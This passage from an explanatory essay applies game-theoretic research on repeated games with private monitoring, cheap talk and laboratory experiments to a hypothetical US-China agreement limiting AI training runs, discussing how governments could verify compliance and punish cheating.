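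Types explain the belief-free route less well, because on that route the uncertainty has to return after every bad report. One could suppose that each government has small private reasons, different every round, that tip its decision. John Harsanyi justified mixed strategies this way, and game theorists call the approach purification. But an indifferent government would then act on those private reasons, and the intelligence report might no longer affect its decision. Kandori reports that Bhaskar, George Mailath and Stephen Morris partly confirmed this worry for perfect monitoring. Strategies that depend only on the previous round cannot be purified by other strategies of that kind, but strategies with unlimited memory can purify them.

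Domestic politics would also push the White House to retaliate. Under the belief-free plan, it would take no action on 63 per cent of its bad reports, and if one of these leaked, it would have to explain why it had punished Beijing over similar evidence a year earlier. If inaction did even slight political damage, the White House would retaliate after every bad report. Beijing would then strictly prefer to comply, and would no longer be willing to punish American violations.

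### Nothing holds cooperation in place

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, asks what happens if a few players experiment with a different strategy. In his model, members of a large population meet in pairs to play the repeated game, and more successful strategies spread over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only belief-free equilibrium that passes even a mild stability test is the one in which everybody always cheats.

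In the running game, a constant cheat gets 0.96 against a state that follows the belief-free plan, the same as a follower would get. Against another constant cheat it gets 0, while a follower gets −0.25 because it keeps honouring the deal most of the time. Cheats therefore never do worse than followers and sometimes do better, so their numbers grow. Heller shows that the belief-based equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara fail for a similar reason, and that the review-phase equilibria, including Sugaya's, fail too.

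The result identifies a real weakness in an agreement between Washington and Beijing. A government that drifted into cheating, perhaps after a change of leadership, would lose nothing on balance, and the other side would be worse off. The result doesn't predict that the agreement would collapse, because the two governments are not a large population and neither can be replaced by a more successful rival. Stable cooperation is known to be possible if the players' signals are sufficiently correlated, or if they can tell each other what they saw. Heller leaves open whether some undiscovered mechanism could make cooperation stable when signals are independent and the players cannot talk.

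## Theory: when both sides' intelligence nearly agrees

The threat to punish failed earlier because errors in American reports were independent of errors in Chinese ones. But two intelligence services that watch the same power plants and read the same leaked documents will sometimes make the same mistake, so a government with a bad report can guess that its rival has one too. Game theorists call monitoring "almost public" when private signals are so strongly correlated that each player usually knows what the other saw.

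Mailath and Morris studied this case in 2002 and gave a more general treatment in 2006. They start from a game with a public signal, then give each player a private signal and a rule for translating it into one of the public ones. The private version counts as close to the public one if two conditions hold. First, the chance that everyone's signal translates into "alarm" must be nearly the same as the chance of a public alarm. Second, a player whose signal translates into "alarm" must be nearly certain that everyone else's does too, whatever the players have been doing. This is weaker than common knowledge, since near-certainty about the others is enough.

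### Accurate services and rare alarms

In this version of the model, a single event replaces the separate reports about each state. For instance, a leaked shipping record might list thousands of advanced chips that belong to no declared cluster, without showing which country has them. We call such a leak an alarm and a round without one an all-clear. Each service reads the event correctly with probability 0.98, and the two services' mistakes are independent.

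Suppose alarms occur in 10 per cent of rounds. Washington reads an alarm, correctly or by mistake, with probability 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.116. Both services read an alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.98² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0964. So if Washington reads an alarm, the chance that Beijing has read one too is 0.0964/0.116, or 83 per cent.

If alarms occur in only 2 per cent of rounds, the same calculation gives 0.0196/0.0392, or 50 per cent. The two services still agree in 96 per cent of rounds, but in nearly all of those rounds nothing happened. To get back to 83 per cent, each service would have to cut its error rate from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The theory allows for this because Mailath and Morris fix the frequency of each public signal before asking how small the errors must be, so rarer alarms require more accurate services.

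Whether 83 per cent is enough depends on what each government stands to lose. Suppose that in the running game an alarm has probability 0.1 if both states honour the deal, 0.85 if one cheats and 0.9 if both do. Each state honours the deal after reading an all-clear and cheats after reading an alarm. These numbers and the results derived from them are illustrative and do not come from Mailath and Morris. If the event were fully public, this rule would be an equilibrium worth 0.68 to each state. With private readings, Washington should cheat after an alarm only if it is confident enough that Beijing will cheat too, because cheating alone would probably set off another alarm and end cooperation that was still intact.

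| Alarms when both honour | Accuracy of each service | Chance the rival also read an alarm | Confidence needed to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 83% | 89% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| 2% | 98% | 50% | 94% |
| 2% | 99% | 67% | 95% |

The threat is credible only with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate and 99 per cent accuracy, and then only barely. When false alarms are rarer, the agreement is worth more, so Washington has more to lose by punishing alone. It therefore needs to be surer that Beijing will punish too, but it is less sure. With a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, each service's error rate would have to fall below about one in a thousand for the threat to be credible.

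Better intelligence helps here, although it made the first-round problem worse when the signals were independent. A leaked shipping record can exist even if both states are honest, so Washington doesn't have to dismiss its alarm as an error. The more accurate the two intelligence services are, the surer Washington can be that Beijing has read the same record and will act on it.

### Why a short memory survives

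A strategy has bounded recall if a player's action on any date depends only on a fixed number of recent signals. The rule in the table depends only on the latest reading, so it has bounded recall. Mailath and Morris prove that every strict public equilibrium with bounded recall remains an equilibrium when the signals become private, as long as they stay close enough to public. In a strict equilibrium, each player does worse by departing from the plan, so a little doubt about what the others saw doesn't change its choice.

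Memory length matters because disagreements accumulate. With 99 per cent accuracy, the two services have identical records of the last two rounds 96 per cent of the time, but identical records of the last 20 only 67 per cent of the time. Under the one-round rule, old disagreements have no effect. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, a government that reads an alarm can be at least 91 per cent sure that its rival has just read one too.

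Grim trigger has no such limit, since one alarm in the first round still determines behaviour in the hundredth. At 99 per cent accuracy, however, it passes the test it failed earlier. After a first alarm, Washington gets 0.014 from punishing and 0.007 from ignoring the alarm, so it carries out the threat.

Now suppose Washington has switched to cheating and then reads an all-clear. All-clears have probability 0.15 if only Washington is cheating and 0.1 if both states are, so this one is weak evidence that Beijing missed the alarm and is still honouring the deal. Washington's estimate of the probability that this has happened rises from 9 to 12 per cent, which is already enough to make it want to return to cooperation. After ten all-clears in a row, the estimate is 59 per cent. Grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium because it requires Washington to keep cheating regardless.

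Mailath and Morris find that grim trigger fails in this way, no matter how close to public the signals are, whenever an all-clear is more likely with one cheat than with two. If an all-clear is less likely with one cheat, grim trigger still works, but only if the players receive nothing more detailed than "alarm" or "all-clear". In another example, one player can distinguish two kinds of good signal, and one kind is slightly more likely when the rival is still cooperating. After a long enough run of that kind, the player believes that its rival never stopped cooperating. Their main negative theorem extends this result to a wide class of strategies with unlimited memory. One player with sufficiently varied private information is enough to cause the failure.

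Making grim trigger more lenient doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mailath and Morris consider a version that starts permanent punishment after any two alarms, however far apart, and it never survives. Suppose Washington reads its first alarm after a very long quiet period. At 99 per cent accuracy, Beijing has had about a one-in-ninety chance of misreading each quiet round as an alarm, so it has probably done so at least once. Washington's first alarm may therefore be Beijing's second. A version that requires two alarms in a row can survive because one all-clear resets both counts, but only if the frequency of alarms meets certain conditions.

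A short punishment can also require a long memory. Under one possible rule, a state that reads an alarm cheats for one round and then honours the deal for the next, whatever it has read in the meantime. If one alarm follows another and Beijing misses the first, it starts its punishment a round late and stays out of step with the other side until the next all-clear. No fixed number of recent alarms is enough to tell which state should be cheating now.

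The histories that cause these failures are rare, but Mailath and Morris point out that making an exception for one seems to require changes at other histories, until little is left of the original plan. Their results concern particular strategies, so they don't show that cooperation itself is impossible. They also don't cover strategies that rely on indifference, including the belief-free ones.

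### What a short memory costs

This robustness would be worth less if forgetting the past reduced what an agreement could achieve. Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota found that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, any limit on memory sharply reduces the cooperation available. In *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?*, Hörner and Olszewski (2009) trace that result to a further restriction Cole and Kocherlakota imposed. Hörner and Olszewski prove a folk theorem for public but noisy signals using only finite memory, then extend it to private signals that are close to public.

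An earlier draft, *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski 2006), sets out their construction. Long phases of ordinary play alternate with shorter ones in which the players use their actions as a code. The code records how each player should fare in the next ordinary phase, so the players don't need to remember anything older.

The proof has demanding conditions. The players need a public lottery, and the memory their strategies use grows as they become more patient. Each combination of actions must also produce its own statistical pattern of signals. When two states each choose between honouring and cheating, this requires at least four possible signals, but the alarm game has only two. With two players, the theorem covers only outcomes that both prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. This excludes little in the prisoner's dilemma,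 because the one-shot equilibrium is mutual cheating, which is also the worst outcome either side can be forced to accept.

Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, add that players in these coding phases must be indifferent between several messages, so the strategies depend on fine details of the monitoring, as belief-free ones do. They avoid most of this dependence by assuming that signals are nearly perfect as well as nearly public. In their simplest construction, certain dates are fixed in advance as announcement periods. Only the players' actions on those dates determine whether the next stretch of play will be cooperation or punishment, so a disagreement about earlier events cannot last beyond the next announcement period. Their proof also replaces a flawed one in Mailath and Morris (2002).

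### What the two services would have in common

None of these papers discusses intelligence agencies, so applying their results to AI programmes is an inference from the models. The main question is how much of the evidence about a suspected training run both governments would see.

The two governments would have some of the same intelligence. Both can photograph the same power plants and follow chips from the same few suppliers. They read the same press leaks and company announcements, and either can test a published model to estimate how much computation went into it.

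Other evidence is available to only one side. An agent inside a Chinese laboratory or access to a cloud provider's network might give Washington detailed information about a run without revealing what Beijing believes. Under a short-memory rule, this would do little harm as long as Washington still expected Beijing to interpret the visible events the same way it did. Under a long-memory rule, Washington could use such sources to form its own view of whether Beijing was still cooperating, which can be enough to undo the agreement even if only one side has them.

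Each government also knows its own conduct. If the suspicious chips appear to be in China but Beijing knows it has no secret cluster, it may dismiss the leak and be surprised when Washington acts on it. To predict the American response, Beijing has to judge how the evidence looks to Washington, and knowing the truth doesn't help much with that. For coordination alone, a faulty shipping record that misleads both sides can be more useful than an accurate report that only one side has.

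Correlation has a different effect among allies, where it makes agreeing reports weaker evidence. Suppose Washington thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Beijing is running a secret programme. Three allied services then report one, each with the one-in-ten error rate used earlier. If their sources are independent, the chance rises to 99 per cent. If all three are repeating the same informant, their reports count as only one, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Washington could easily mistake the repeated reports for independent confirmation, especially if each ally disguised its source before passing the report on.

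Overlapping sources can therefore weaken a case and also make a response easier to coordinate. If three allied services repeat the same newspaper story, they still have one piece of evidence about what China did. But Chinese officials will have read the story too, and will know that American officials have. When allies share a report from one secret informant, they gain neither independent confirmation nor any assurance about what Beijing knows.

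### Responding to recent, visible events

The models suggest that an AI agreement should tie its responses to recent events that both sides can see. A satellite image of an undeclared site, or a published AI model more capable than the declared training runs could produce, would be a better trigger than an intercept. Governments could still use secret intelligence to decide where to look for visible evidence. The agreement could also set regular review dates, like Mailath and Olszewski's announcement periods, when each side would either resume compliance or openly suspend it.

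In the numerical example, agreements also work better with triggers that are not too rare and with short responses. The two sides can more easily act together on a shared alarm that occurs in one round in ten than on one that occurs in one round in fifty, but the more frequent alarm produces more false alarms. If readings were fully public, cutting alarms from 10 to 2 per cent of rounds would raise the agreement's value from 0.68 to 0.91, but services that are 99 per cent accurate can sustain only the version with more alarms.

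A state that could hide a run from satellites and the press would escape punishment under such an agreement, even if the other side had good secret evidence. A run discovered two years later could also go unpunished under a strict limit on memory. The agreement could avoid this by counting time from the disclosure, which both governments can date, rather than from the run. To act on evidence that only one side holds, governments would have to share some of it, and Mailath and Morris take their negative results as a reason to value public communication.

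## Theory: telling the other side what was seen

Suppose the two governments add a meeting to the reference agreement after each round, where American and Chinese delegates each announce whether their intelligence service has reported a violation. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them does not directly affect either side's payoffs and neither side can check them. But both sides hear every announcement, so the announcements are common knowledge even though the evidence stays secret. In *Topics in Repeated Games*, a lecture at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) lists public communication as one of four main approaches to private monitoring, because it lets theorists analyse the game much like one with public signals.

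If both delegations always told the truth, their announcements would contain the same information as the joint inspectors' findings. The two governments could then go back to the public lottery, which ends the agreement one time in sixteen after a bad finding, and the agreement would be worth 0.90.

Theorists worked out much of this for cartels. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, consider firms that see only their own sales, as in Stigler's cartel. The paper constructs equilibria in which the firms voluntarily share what they have seen, and proves folk theorems for them. The hard part is giving each firm an incentive to tell the truth.

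### When honesty pays

Under the lottery, an American delegate with a bad first-round report would rather keep quiet. Washington would again take the report for a false alarm, and announcing it would create a one-in-sixteen chance of losing an agreement worth about 9 in total, an expected loss of 0.56. Beijing can predict the silence, so the plan fails just as grim trigger did. *Informational Smallness and Private Monitoring in Repeated Games* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2005) makes the general point that players will not reveal private information that may trigger mutual punishment.

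A different penalty could create the opposite temptation. The table shows what each state gets in the next round under three possible responses to an American accusation.

| Response | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No accusation, so no response | 1 | 1 |
| Both states cheat for one round | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States may cheat for one round | 1.36 | −0.36 |
| China alone pays a penalty | 1 | 0.50 |

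If an accusation hurts both states, the United States loses 1 by accusing China, so it will stay silent whatever its analysts find. If an accusation instead lets the United States cheat for one round without punishment, it gains 0.36 by accusing China and will do so every time. In both cases, what the United States announces does not depend on the evidence, so China has no reason to comply.

In the last row, the United States gets 1 whether it accuses China or not, so it gains nothing by lying. China's penalty might be, for instance, to shut down one of its declared clusters for a few weeks, which American satellites could probably confirm. A penalty of 0.50 is the smallest that deters cheating. Cheating makes the penalty 80 percentage points more likely, and the penalty is imposed one round later, so it reduces a cheat's expected payoff by 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.36, which equals the gain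 from cheating. The agreement is then worth 0.96 to each state, as it was under the belief-free plan. Neither government has to randomise, and both know when a penalty is due.

Washington has to be indifferent here for the same reason grim trigger failed. When errors are independent, Washington's expectations don't depend on its own report, so any rule that made it strictly prefer to announce a bad report would also make it prefer to invent one.

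Rivals may not be indifferent to each other's losses. If the United States gained a tenth of what China lost, an accusation would be worth 0.05 to it, and it would always make one. The agreement could charge the accuser a fee of 0.05 to cancel the gain, but only the United States knows how much it gains from China's losses. Laboratory experiments can show whether people tell the truth when they have nothing at stake, but great powers will seldom be in that position.

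### What a third state adds

Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, identifies the same obstacle, which is that a player will not want to trigger a sanction that also hurts it. He finds that this is easier to overcome with at least three players, because they may be able to detect a violation without everyone revealing what they saw. For three or more players, he proves a folk theorem in which players threaten to return to the one-shot equilibrium. He has no equivalent result for two players, but he shows that they can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

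Suppose that Britain joins the reference agreement as a third state and that the penalty is now a payment. The United States reports on China, but any Chinese penalty goes to Britain. Britain reports on the United States, whose penalties go to China, and China reports on Britain, whose penalties go to the United States. No state gains or loses by what it announces. With only two states, the penalty had to be wasted, because paying it to the accuser would have encouraged false accusations. Now a state other than the accuser receives it, so nothing is wasted and the agreement is again worth 1 to each state.

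This arrangement fails if two of the three states are close allies. If Britain would share what it receives with the United States, or return the favour in some other way, the United States would have a reason to accuse China falsely. A third state is most useful if it has little stake in the contest between the other two.

A third party can also help show who broke the rules. McLean and colleagues explain that Matsushima and Kandori's theorem requires that the remaining players' signals can statistically distinguish one player's violation from another's. With only two players, nobody is left to provide those signals. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, points out that no precise evidence exposes a lie about a private signal. If two players send messages that are very unlikely to occur together, neither can tell which of them is more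 suspect. They can still discourage lies by punishing each other with a long spell of mutual cheating, but this also hurts an honest player.

Elchanan Ben-Porath and Michael Kahneman studied an easier case in 1996. According to McLean and colleagues, they proved a folk theorem for games in which at least two other players see each action perfectly. The players announce what they saw, and any player who contradicts the others is drastically punished. Intelligence services cannot work this way, because they make honest mistakes. Two services with independent one-in-ten error rates would contradict each other in 18 per cent of rounds even if both reported truthfully.

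### Reporting less often

Compte also found that players can lose less to punishment by waiting before they reveal what they have seen. Suppose the delegates meet every second round, and China is penalized only if both American reports since the last meeting were bad. If China is honest, this happens one time in a hundred. To deter a single act of cheating, the penalty has to rise from 0.50 to about 5.5, but an honest China incurs it so rarely that the value of the agreement rises from 0.96 to 0.98.

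The saving depends on Washington keeping its first report secret until the meeting. If Beijing learned that the first report was good, it would know that no penalty could follow and would cheat in the second round. A Chinese spy who passed on a reassuring American assessment could therefore undermine the agreement. For the same reason, Beijing must not be able to guess the American report from its own evidence. Compte rules this out by assuming that the two sides' signals are independent.

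Sugaya describes a similar problem with the long review phases in Matsushima's folk theorem. If the players' signals are correlated, a player may realise partway through a review that it has already passed, and cheat for the rest of the review. Sugaya uses public messages between stages of the review to keep the players coordinated, and shows that cooperation is then possible under much weaker assumptions about the signals.

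An AI agreement could not allow long delays in reporting. With meetings every three rounds and a penalty only after three bad reports, the penalty would have to be about 61, or six times what the whole agreement is worth, and no state would accept that to keep the deal.

### Checking one report against another

Governments can relax the requirement of exact indifference if their evidence is correlated, because they can then compare reports. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in 2016 how this could work in Stigler's cartel. When two firms charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together. A firm that secretly undercuts the other gains customers but can no longer judge the other's sales as well from its own.

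Suppose each firm announces whether its sales were high or low, and a price war becomes more likely if the announcements differ. A firm that hasn't cut its price does best by telling the truth, since its own sales are the best clue to what its rival will announce. A firm that has cut its price can lie, but it doesn't know which announcement will match its rival's. The announcements therefore help detect cheating even though neither firm can verify the other's figures.

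The nearest equivalent in the reference agreement might be a declaration of how much power each covered cluster used. The United States could compare China's figures with its own secret measurements. If China had hidden a forbidden run inside a declared cluster and wanted to report a lower figure, it would have to guess how much of the real load the United States had seen. But it could instead report the true figure and lie about what the chips were doing, and the comparison would not expose the lie.

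McLean and colleagues give two conditions under which players will report honestly. Each player must be "informationally small", meaning its report is unlikely to change the group's conclusion much, so it has little to gain from lying. Each player's signal must also change its expectations about that conclusion enough for the others to detect lies statistically. A small penalty for reports that don't fit the others is then enough to keep everyone honest.

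Suppose five services watch for the same event, each reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. One service's report matters only if the other four split evenly, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. Two governments cannot rely on each report mattering so rarely, since each supplies half of the evidence. McLean and colleagues note that both players in a two-player game may fail the first condition even when monitoring is almost public.

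Where the conditions hold, communication also helps strategies with long memories, which can fail without it because the players' records come to differ. If the players announce their signals each round and act only on the shared result, they all have the same record, and McLean and colleagues show that strict strategies of this kind still work.

### Sources and denials

In these models, a government loses nothing by reporting the truth, but in practice an accusation can expose the intelligence source behind it. Even if Washington announced only that it had detected a violation, a guilty Chinese government would learn that its concealment had failed and could start looking for the leak. If a true accusation reduced Washington's payoff by 0.20 through lost intelligence, Washington would keep quiet under the neutral penalty.

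The agreement could give accusers 0.20 to make up for this, but an invented accusation exposes no source, so Washington would break even on a true report and gain 0.20 on a false one. The agreement could instead reward only accusations backed by evidence that a liar could not produce, such as a recording or the location of a site. But such evidence usually reveals the most about how an intelligence service obtained it. Archival studies measure how often governments have withheld such evidence.

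The accused state can also call the evidence a forgery. In the models this makes no difference, because the penalty depends only on what the delegates announce. As with the inspectors' findings, China accepts the penalty even though both governments know the accusation is a false alarm. Refusing it would end an agreement worth nearly ten rounds of cooperation to save half a round. A Chinese leader might find it hard to defend accepting the penalty at home, especially if he suspected the Americans had invented the accusation. He would probably ask for proof, and Washington would have to decide again whether to risk exposing the source.

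An intermediary could reduce the need for disclosure. Wolitzky's lecture considers a mediator who sees all the signals and privately recommends an action to each player, while the players see only their own actions. Any outcome that players can sustain with a given set of signals is also possible under this arrangement, so cooperation doesn't in principle require the two sides to show each other their evidence. Some draft AI treaties propose information bodies that could partly fill this role. But the mediator in the theorem receives the signals directly, whereas a real one would have to get them from intelligence services, which could withhold or distort them.

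### How cartels shared information

Cartels provide some evidence that private information alone is a weak basis for cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues cite a survey by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006), which found that industry associations and joint sales agencies helped cartels by collecting and distributing information. They also cite work by Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz on the cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins. The members went to great lengths to make their sales known to one another and used sales between firms to transfer profits. In a scheme like this, a firm that has sold more than its share can compensate one that has sold less by buying from it, without a price war.

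These firms took a considerable risk by talking. As Kandori notes, antitrust law explicitly prohibits such communication, and meetings and records can become evidence in court. The firms talked anyway, which suggests they thought market signals were not enough. Governments face no such prohibition, so they should find it easier to meet and exchange data. But the evidence from these firms is indirect and probably skewed, because investigators are more likely to catch cartels that hold meetings and keep records. Firms that colluded silently may be missing from the sample.

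The comparison supports exchanging declarations more than sharing secret intelligence. Cartel members reported their own sales, while the American delegate in the reference agreement reports on China. A firm that has to pay when its sales are high will be tempted to understate them, but an accountant can audit its invoices and delivery records. An auditor would find it much harder to confirm a report from an agent inside a Chinese laboratory without learning who the agent was.

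A firm in a cartel can also disclose this month's sales and still count next month's. Cartel members can settle a dispute with money or a few shipments of lysine, but Washington and Beijing have no agreed compensation for an undeclared training run. If the run gave one of them a lasting lead, a later payment might not make up for the other's loss.

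## Experiments: how people cooperate when signals are private

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see what each party privately knew, so they cannot tell whether a punishment followed a bad signal. In an experiment, researchers generate the signals and can compare what each participant saw with what that participant did. Aoyagi and colleagues ran such an experiment with the game from the earlier sections, changing only who saw the signals.

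### One game, three kinds of monitoring

The experiment took place at New York University with 206 people, of whom 66 played under perfect monitoring, 68 under public monitoring and 72 under private monitoring. A computer paired them anonymously. After each round the game had a one-in-ten chance of ending, and when it ended everyone started again with a new partner. The longest game lasted 37 rounds. Participants earned about $33 on average for a 100-minute session.

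In the two noisy versions, signals were right 90 per cent of the time. Players could have worked out their partner's true choice from their own scores, so the experimenters tied scores to the signal instead. A player who cooperated got 46 points after a good signal and 8 after a bad one, while a player who cheated got 54 or 16. Scores under perfect monitoring had the same random element.

The cooperation rates below come from the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience. The last two rows show, in percentage points, how much less often players cooperated after a bad signal than after a good one.

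| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Pairs in which both made the same choice | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Observed response to a bad signal | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| Predicted response to a bad signal | 29 | 37 | 37 |

People cooperated about as often under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring, where they could see everything. In the first round, the only statistically significant difference was between public and private monitoring. Over all rounds, people cooperated significantly more under public than under perfect monitoring, and the rate under private monitoring did not differ significantly from either.

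The experiment shows that cooperation doesn't collapse under private monitoring, but secrecy may still reduce it. Over all rounds, cooperation was 12 percentage points lower under private than under public monitoring, the same as the gap between perfect and public monitoring. With only four sessions of each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Aoyagi and colleagues also used data from earlier experiments to predict how often people would cooperate if they played this game only once. First-round cooperation under private monitoring was 26 or 35 per cent higher than predicted, depending on which experiments they included.

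Partners also coordinated better than theory suggests. After the first round, they made the same choice about 12 percentage points more often than if each had chosen independently at the observed rates. They didn't need to guess each other's signals to do this, because a pair that included a player who always cheated would soon settle into mutual cheating, while two cooperative players would mostly stay cooperative. Aoyagi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether coordination was worse under private than under public monitoring, calling the difference significant in one passage and insignificant in another.

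All these figures come from the 2015 working paper. *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018) says that a 2018 version of the paper had separate treatments with low and high noise, so the numbers in the published article may differ. In the 2019 abstract, Aoyagi and colleagues still report that people sustained cooperation in every version of the experiment and that noise made their strategies more complex and more lenient, but they no longer mention a difference in forgiveness.

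### Slow to punish

Aoyagi and colleagues estimated people's strategies by finding which mixture of 15 candidates from earlier experiments best fitted the players' choices. Under private monitoring, about 27 per cent of players always cheated. Only 1 per cent used plain grim trigger, compared with 12 per cent under perfect monitoring, which fits the theory.

About 20 per cent of players kept a running score, which was the most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring. The score starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the score is negative. A bad signal in the first round brings immediate punishment, but a partner with a good record can produce two bad signals in a row without being punished. Another 10 per cent of players cooperated until they saw three bad signals in a row and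 then cheated for ever.

Lenient strategies accounted for 51 per cent of play under private monitoring, 48 per cent under public and 33 per cent under perfect. The difference between private and perfect isn't statistically significant in these estimates. But when Aoyagi and colleagues looked directly at players who had always cooperated and then received a bad signal, they found significantly more leniency under both kinds of noisy monitoring than under perfect monitoring. However, people were less trusting when signals were private. About 20 per cent cooperated unconditionally under public monitoring, compared with 3 per cent under private.

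Calculations from the running game, rather than experimental results, show what such leniency can deter. Suppose Washington punishes permanently after three bad reports in a row. On the scale where unbroken cooperation is worth 1, Beijing gets 0.99 by always honouring the deal and 0.43 by always cheating. Cheating every second round is worth only 0.88, because a single false alarm between two violations is enough to complete the sequence. But cheating every third round is worth 1.08, more than always honouring the deal. A lenient policy can therefore deter a sustained secret programme but fail to deter an occasional large training run.

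The players' willingness to punish at all is consistent with the earlier theory, because they weren't certain that their partners had cooperated. When 61 per cent of people cooperate in the first round, about 85 per cent of the bad signals in that round come from real cheating.

Players still had some reason to give a partner the benefit of the doubt. About 32 per cent of players used strategies that Aoyagi and colleagues class as uncooperative. That is below the threshold in the earlier example, where punishing a bad first report was worthwhile for Washington only if its initial suspicion was at least 39 per cent. The comparison is rough, since hardly anyone in the laboratory played grim trigger. People who had cooperated and then received a bad private signal cooperated again 47 per cent of the time.

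### How strongly people respond to a bad signal

If people played the simplest belief-free strategy, cooperation would fall after a bad signal by 37 percentage points under public and private monitoring, and by 29 under perfect monitoring. It actually fell by 35 points under perfect monitoring, 30 under private, and 25 under public. The shortfall from the prediction is significant under private monitoring but only marginally significant under public monitoring.

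A likely reason is that many players looked further back than the latest signal, as the running score requires. In the second round, when players had seen only one signal, the responses were 18 points under perfect monitoring, 24 under public and 31 under private. That is closer to the predicted order, but the differences are not statistically significant.

The averages also combine very different people. Players who always cheat don't respond to signals, while players who had just cooperated did so again 92 per cent of the time after a good private signal and 47 per cent after a bad one. This 45-point drop is larger than the theory requires. So a player who considered cheating was uncertain mainly about what kind of partner he had. This supports interpreting mixed strategies as cases where each government follows a definite plan that its rival doesn't know.

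The theory also predicts that people should respond less strongly to more accurate signals, because a bad signal is then more likely to result from cheating and a weaker response is enough to deter it. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019) tested this experimentally in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*. In an earlier paper that Aoyagi and colleagues summarise, Matsushima and Toyama compared private signals that were right 90 per cent of the time with signals that were right 60 per cent of the time. People cooperated more when signals were more accurate, but they also responded more strongly to those signals, contrary to the prediction. Matsushima and Toyama suggested that people play a form of tit-for-tat in which cooperating and cheating carry psychological costs.

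The finding plausibly holds for governments too, since leaders are probably more willing to retaliate when they trust the evidence. It is also mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, since people cooperated more when their private signals were more accurate.

*Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Frechette, 2009) found that even when all players saw the same signal, their payoffs fell as it became less accurate. Players earned less than the theoretical maximum when noise was low, but more than it when noise was high. People can therefore sometimes cooperate more than self-interest alone would support in theory, but a government couldn't count on a rival to do so.

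### When it helps to see the same signals

*Private Monitoring Revisited* reports experiments with several sets of payoffs. Public signals produced more cooperation than private ones only when cooperation was costly and brought too little benefit. In those games, people were also more lenient and forgiving when the signals were public.

The relevant measure is the benefit-cost ratio, which is what a player's cooperation gives the other player divided by what the cooperating player gives up. In the running game, a state that honours the deal loses g and the other side gains 1 + g, so the ratio is (1 + g)/g, or 3.8. It falls to 2 if g is 1, and to 1.33 if g is 3. An AI agreement would have a low ratio if one secret training run could bring a large lead. Shared evidence would then help most in the agreements that are hardest to sustain.

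Dvorak and Fehrler's results don't fit this pattern well. In their game, the gain from cheating was as large as the whole benefit of mutual cooperation, and the loss from being cheated was twice as large. The chance of another round was 80 per cent. Among people who couldn't communicate, neither the level of cooperation nor its stability depended on the kind of monitoring. In the last three games, estimated first-round cooperation was 38 per cent under perfect monitoring, 28 per cent under public and 43 per cent under private. The game may have been too harsh for public signals to make a difference. If so, sharing evidence would help in agreements that are difficult but not nearly hopeless.

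### Talking before and during the game

Dvorak and Fehrler were mainly interested in communication. Their 458 participants in Konstanz played under the same three kinds of monitoring, with signals that were right 90 per cent of the time. One group couldn't talk, a second could chat freely with their partner for two minutes before the first round, and a third could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. Everyone played seven games with different partners.

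Compared with silence, one conversation raised average cooperation by 53 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 39 under public monitoring and 44 under private monitoring. But when signals were noisy, the effect faded during the game. The table shows how many percentage points cooperation fell over 11 rounds.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat before the first round only | 10 | 31 | 35 |
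| Chat before every round | 0 | 8 | less than 1 |

These figures cover all seven games. In the last three, cooperation under private monitoring still fell by 36 points with a single chat and by 12 with repeated chats, but this difference was only marginally significant, and under public monitoring it wasn't significant. In the published version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) conclude that an initial chat is enough when players can see each other's choices, and that repeated communication matters when they are also unsure what has happened so far.

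This is evidence for holding regular meetings under the reference agreement. A summit that settles the rules is like the first chat in that it gets cooperation started, but it doesn't help much when a disputed report arrives two years later. Participants also still needed to talk when signals were public, so the two governments would still need somewhere to discuss a shared inspectorate's findings.

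Dvorak and Fehrler report that people used the chat mainly to coordinate and exchange information, and that many truthfully revealed their private signals. In the earlier theory, players kept quiet because they feared mutual punishment, but in an open chat a player could report a bad signal and propose to keep cooperating.

Under private monitoring, many players who had cooperated and then received a bad signal kept cooperating. They did so an estimated 43 per cent of the time with no chat, 59 per cent with one chat and 73 per cent with repeated chats. Talk also helped pairs recover from cheating. Players who had cheated and received a bad signal returned to cooperation 37 per cent of the time with repeated chats, but only 7 per cent with a single chat and 4 per cent with none.

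Free conversation goes well beyond the delegates' announcements of "violation" or "no violation" in the theoretical version. It lets people explain themselves, apologise, make promises and build trust, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exchanging signals. Diplomats could do some of these things, but they would find it harder to be candid about a secret source, which had no equivalent in the laboratory.

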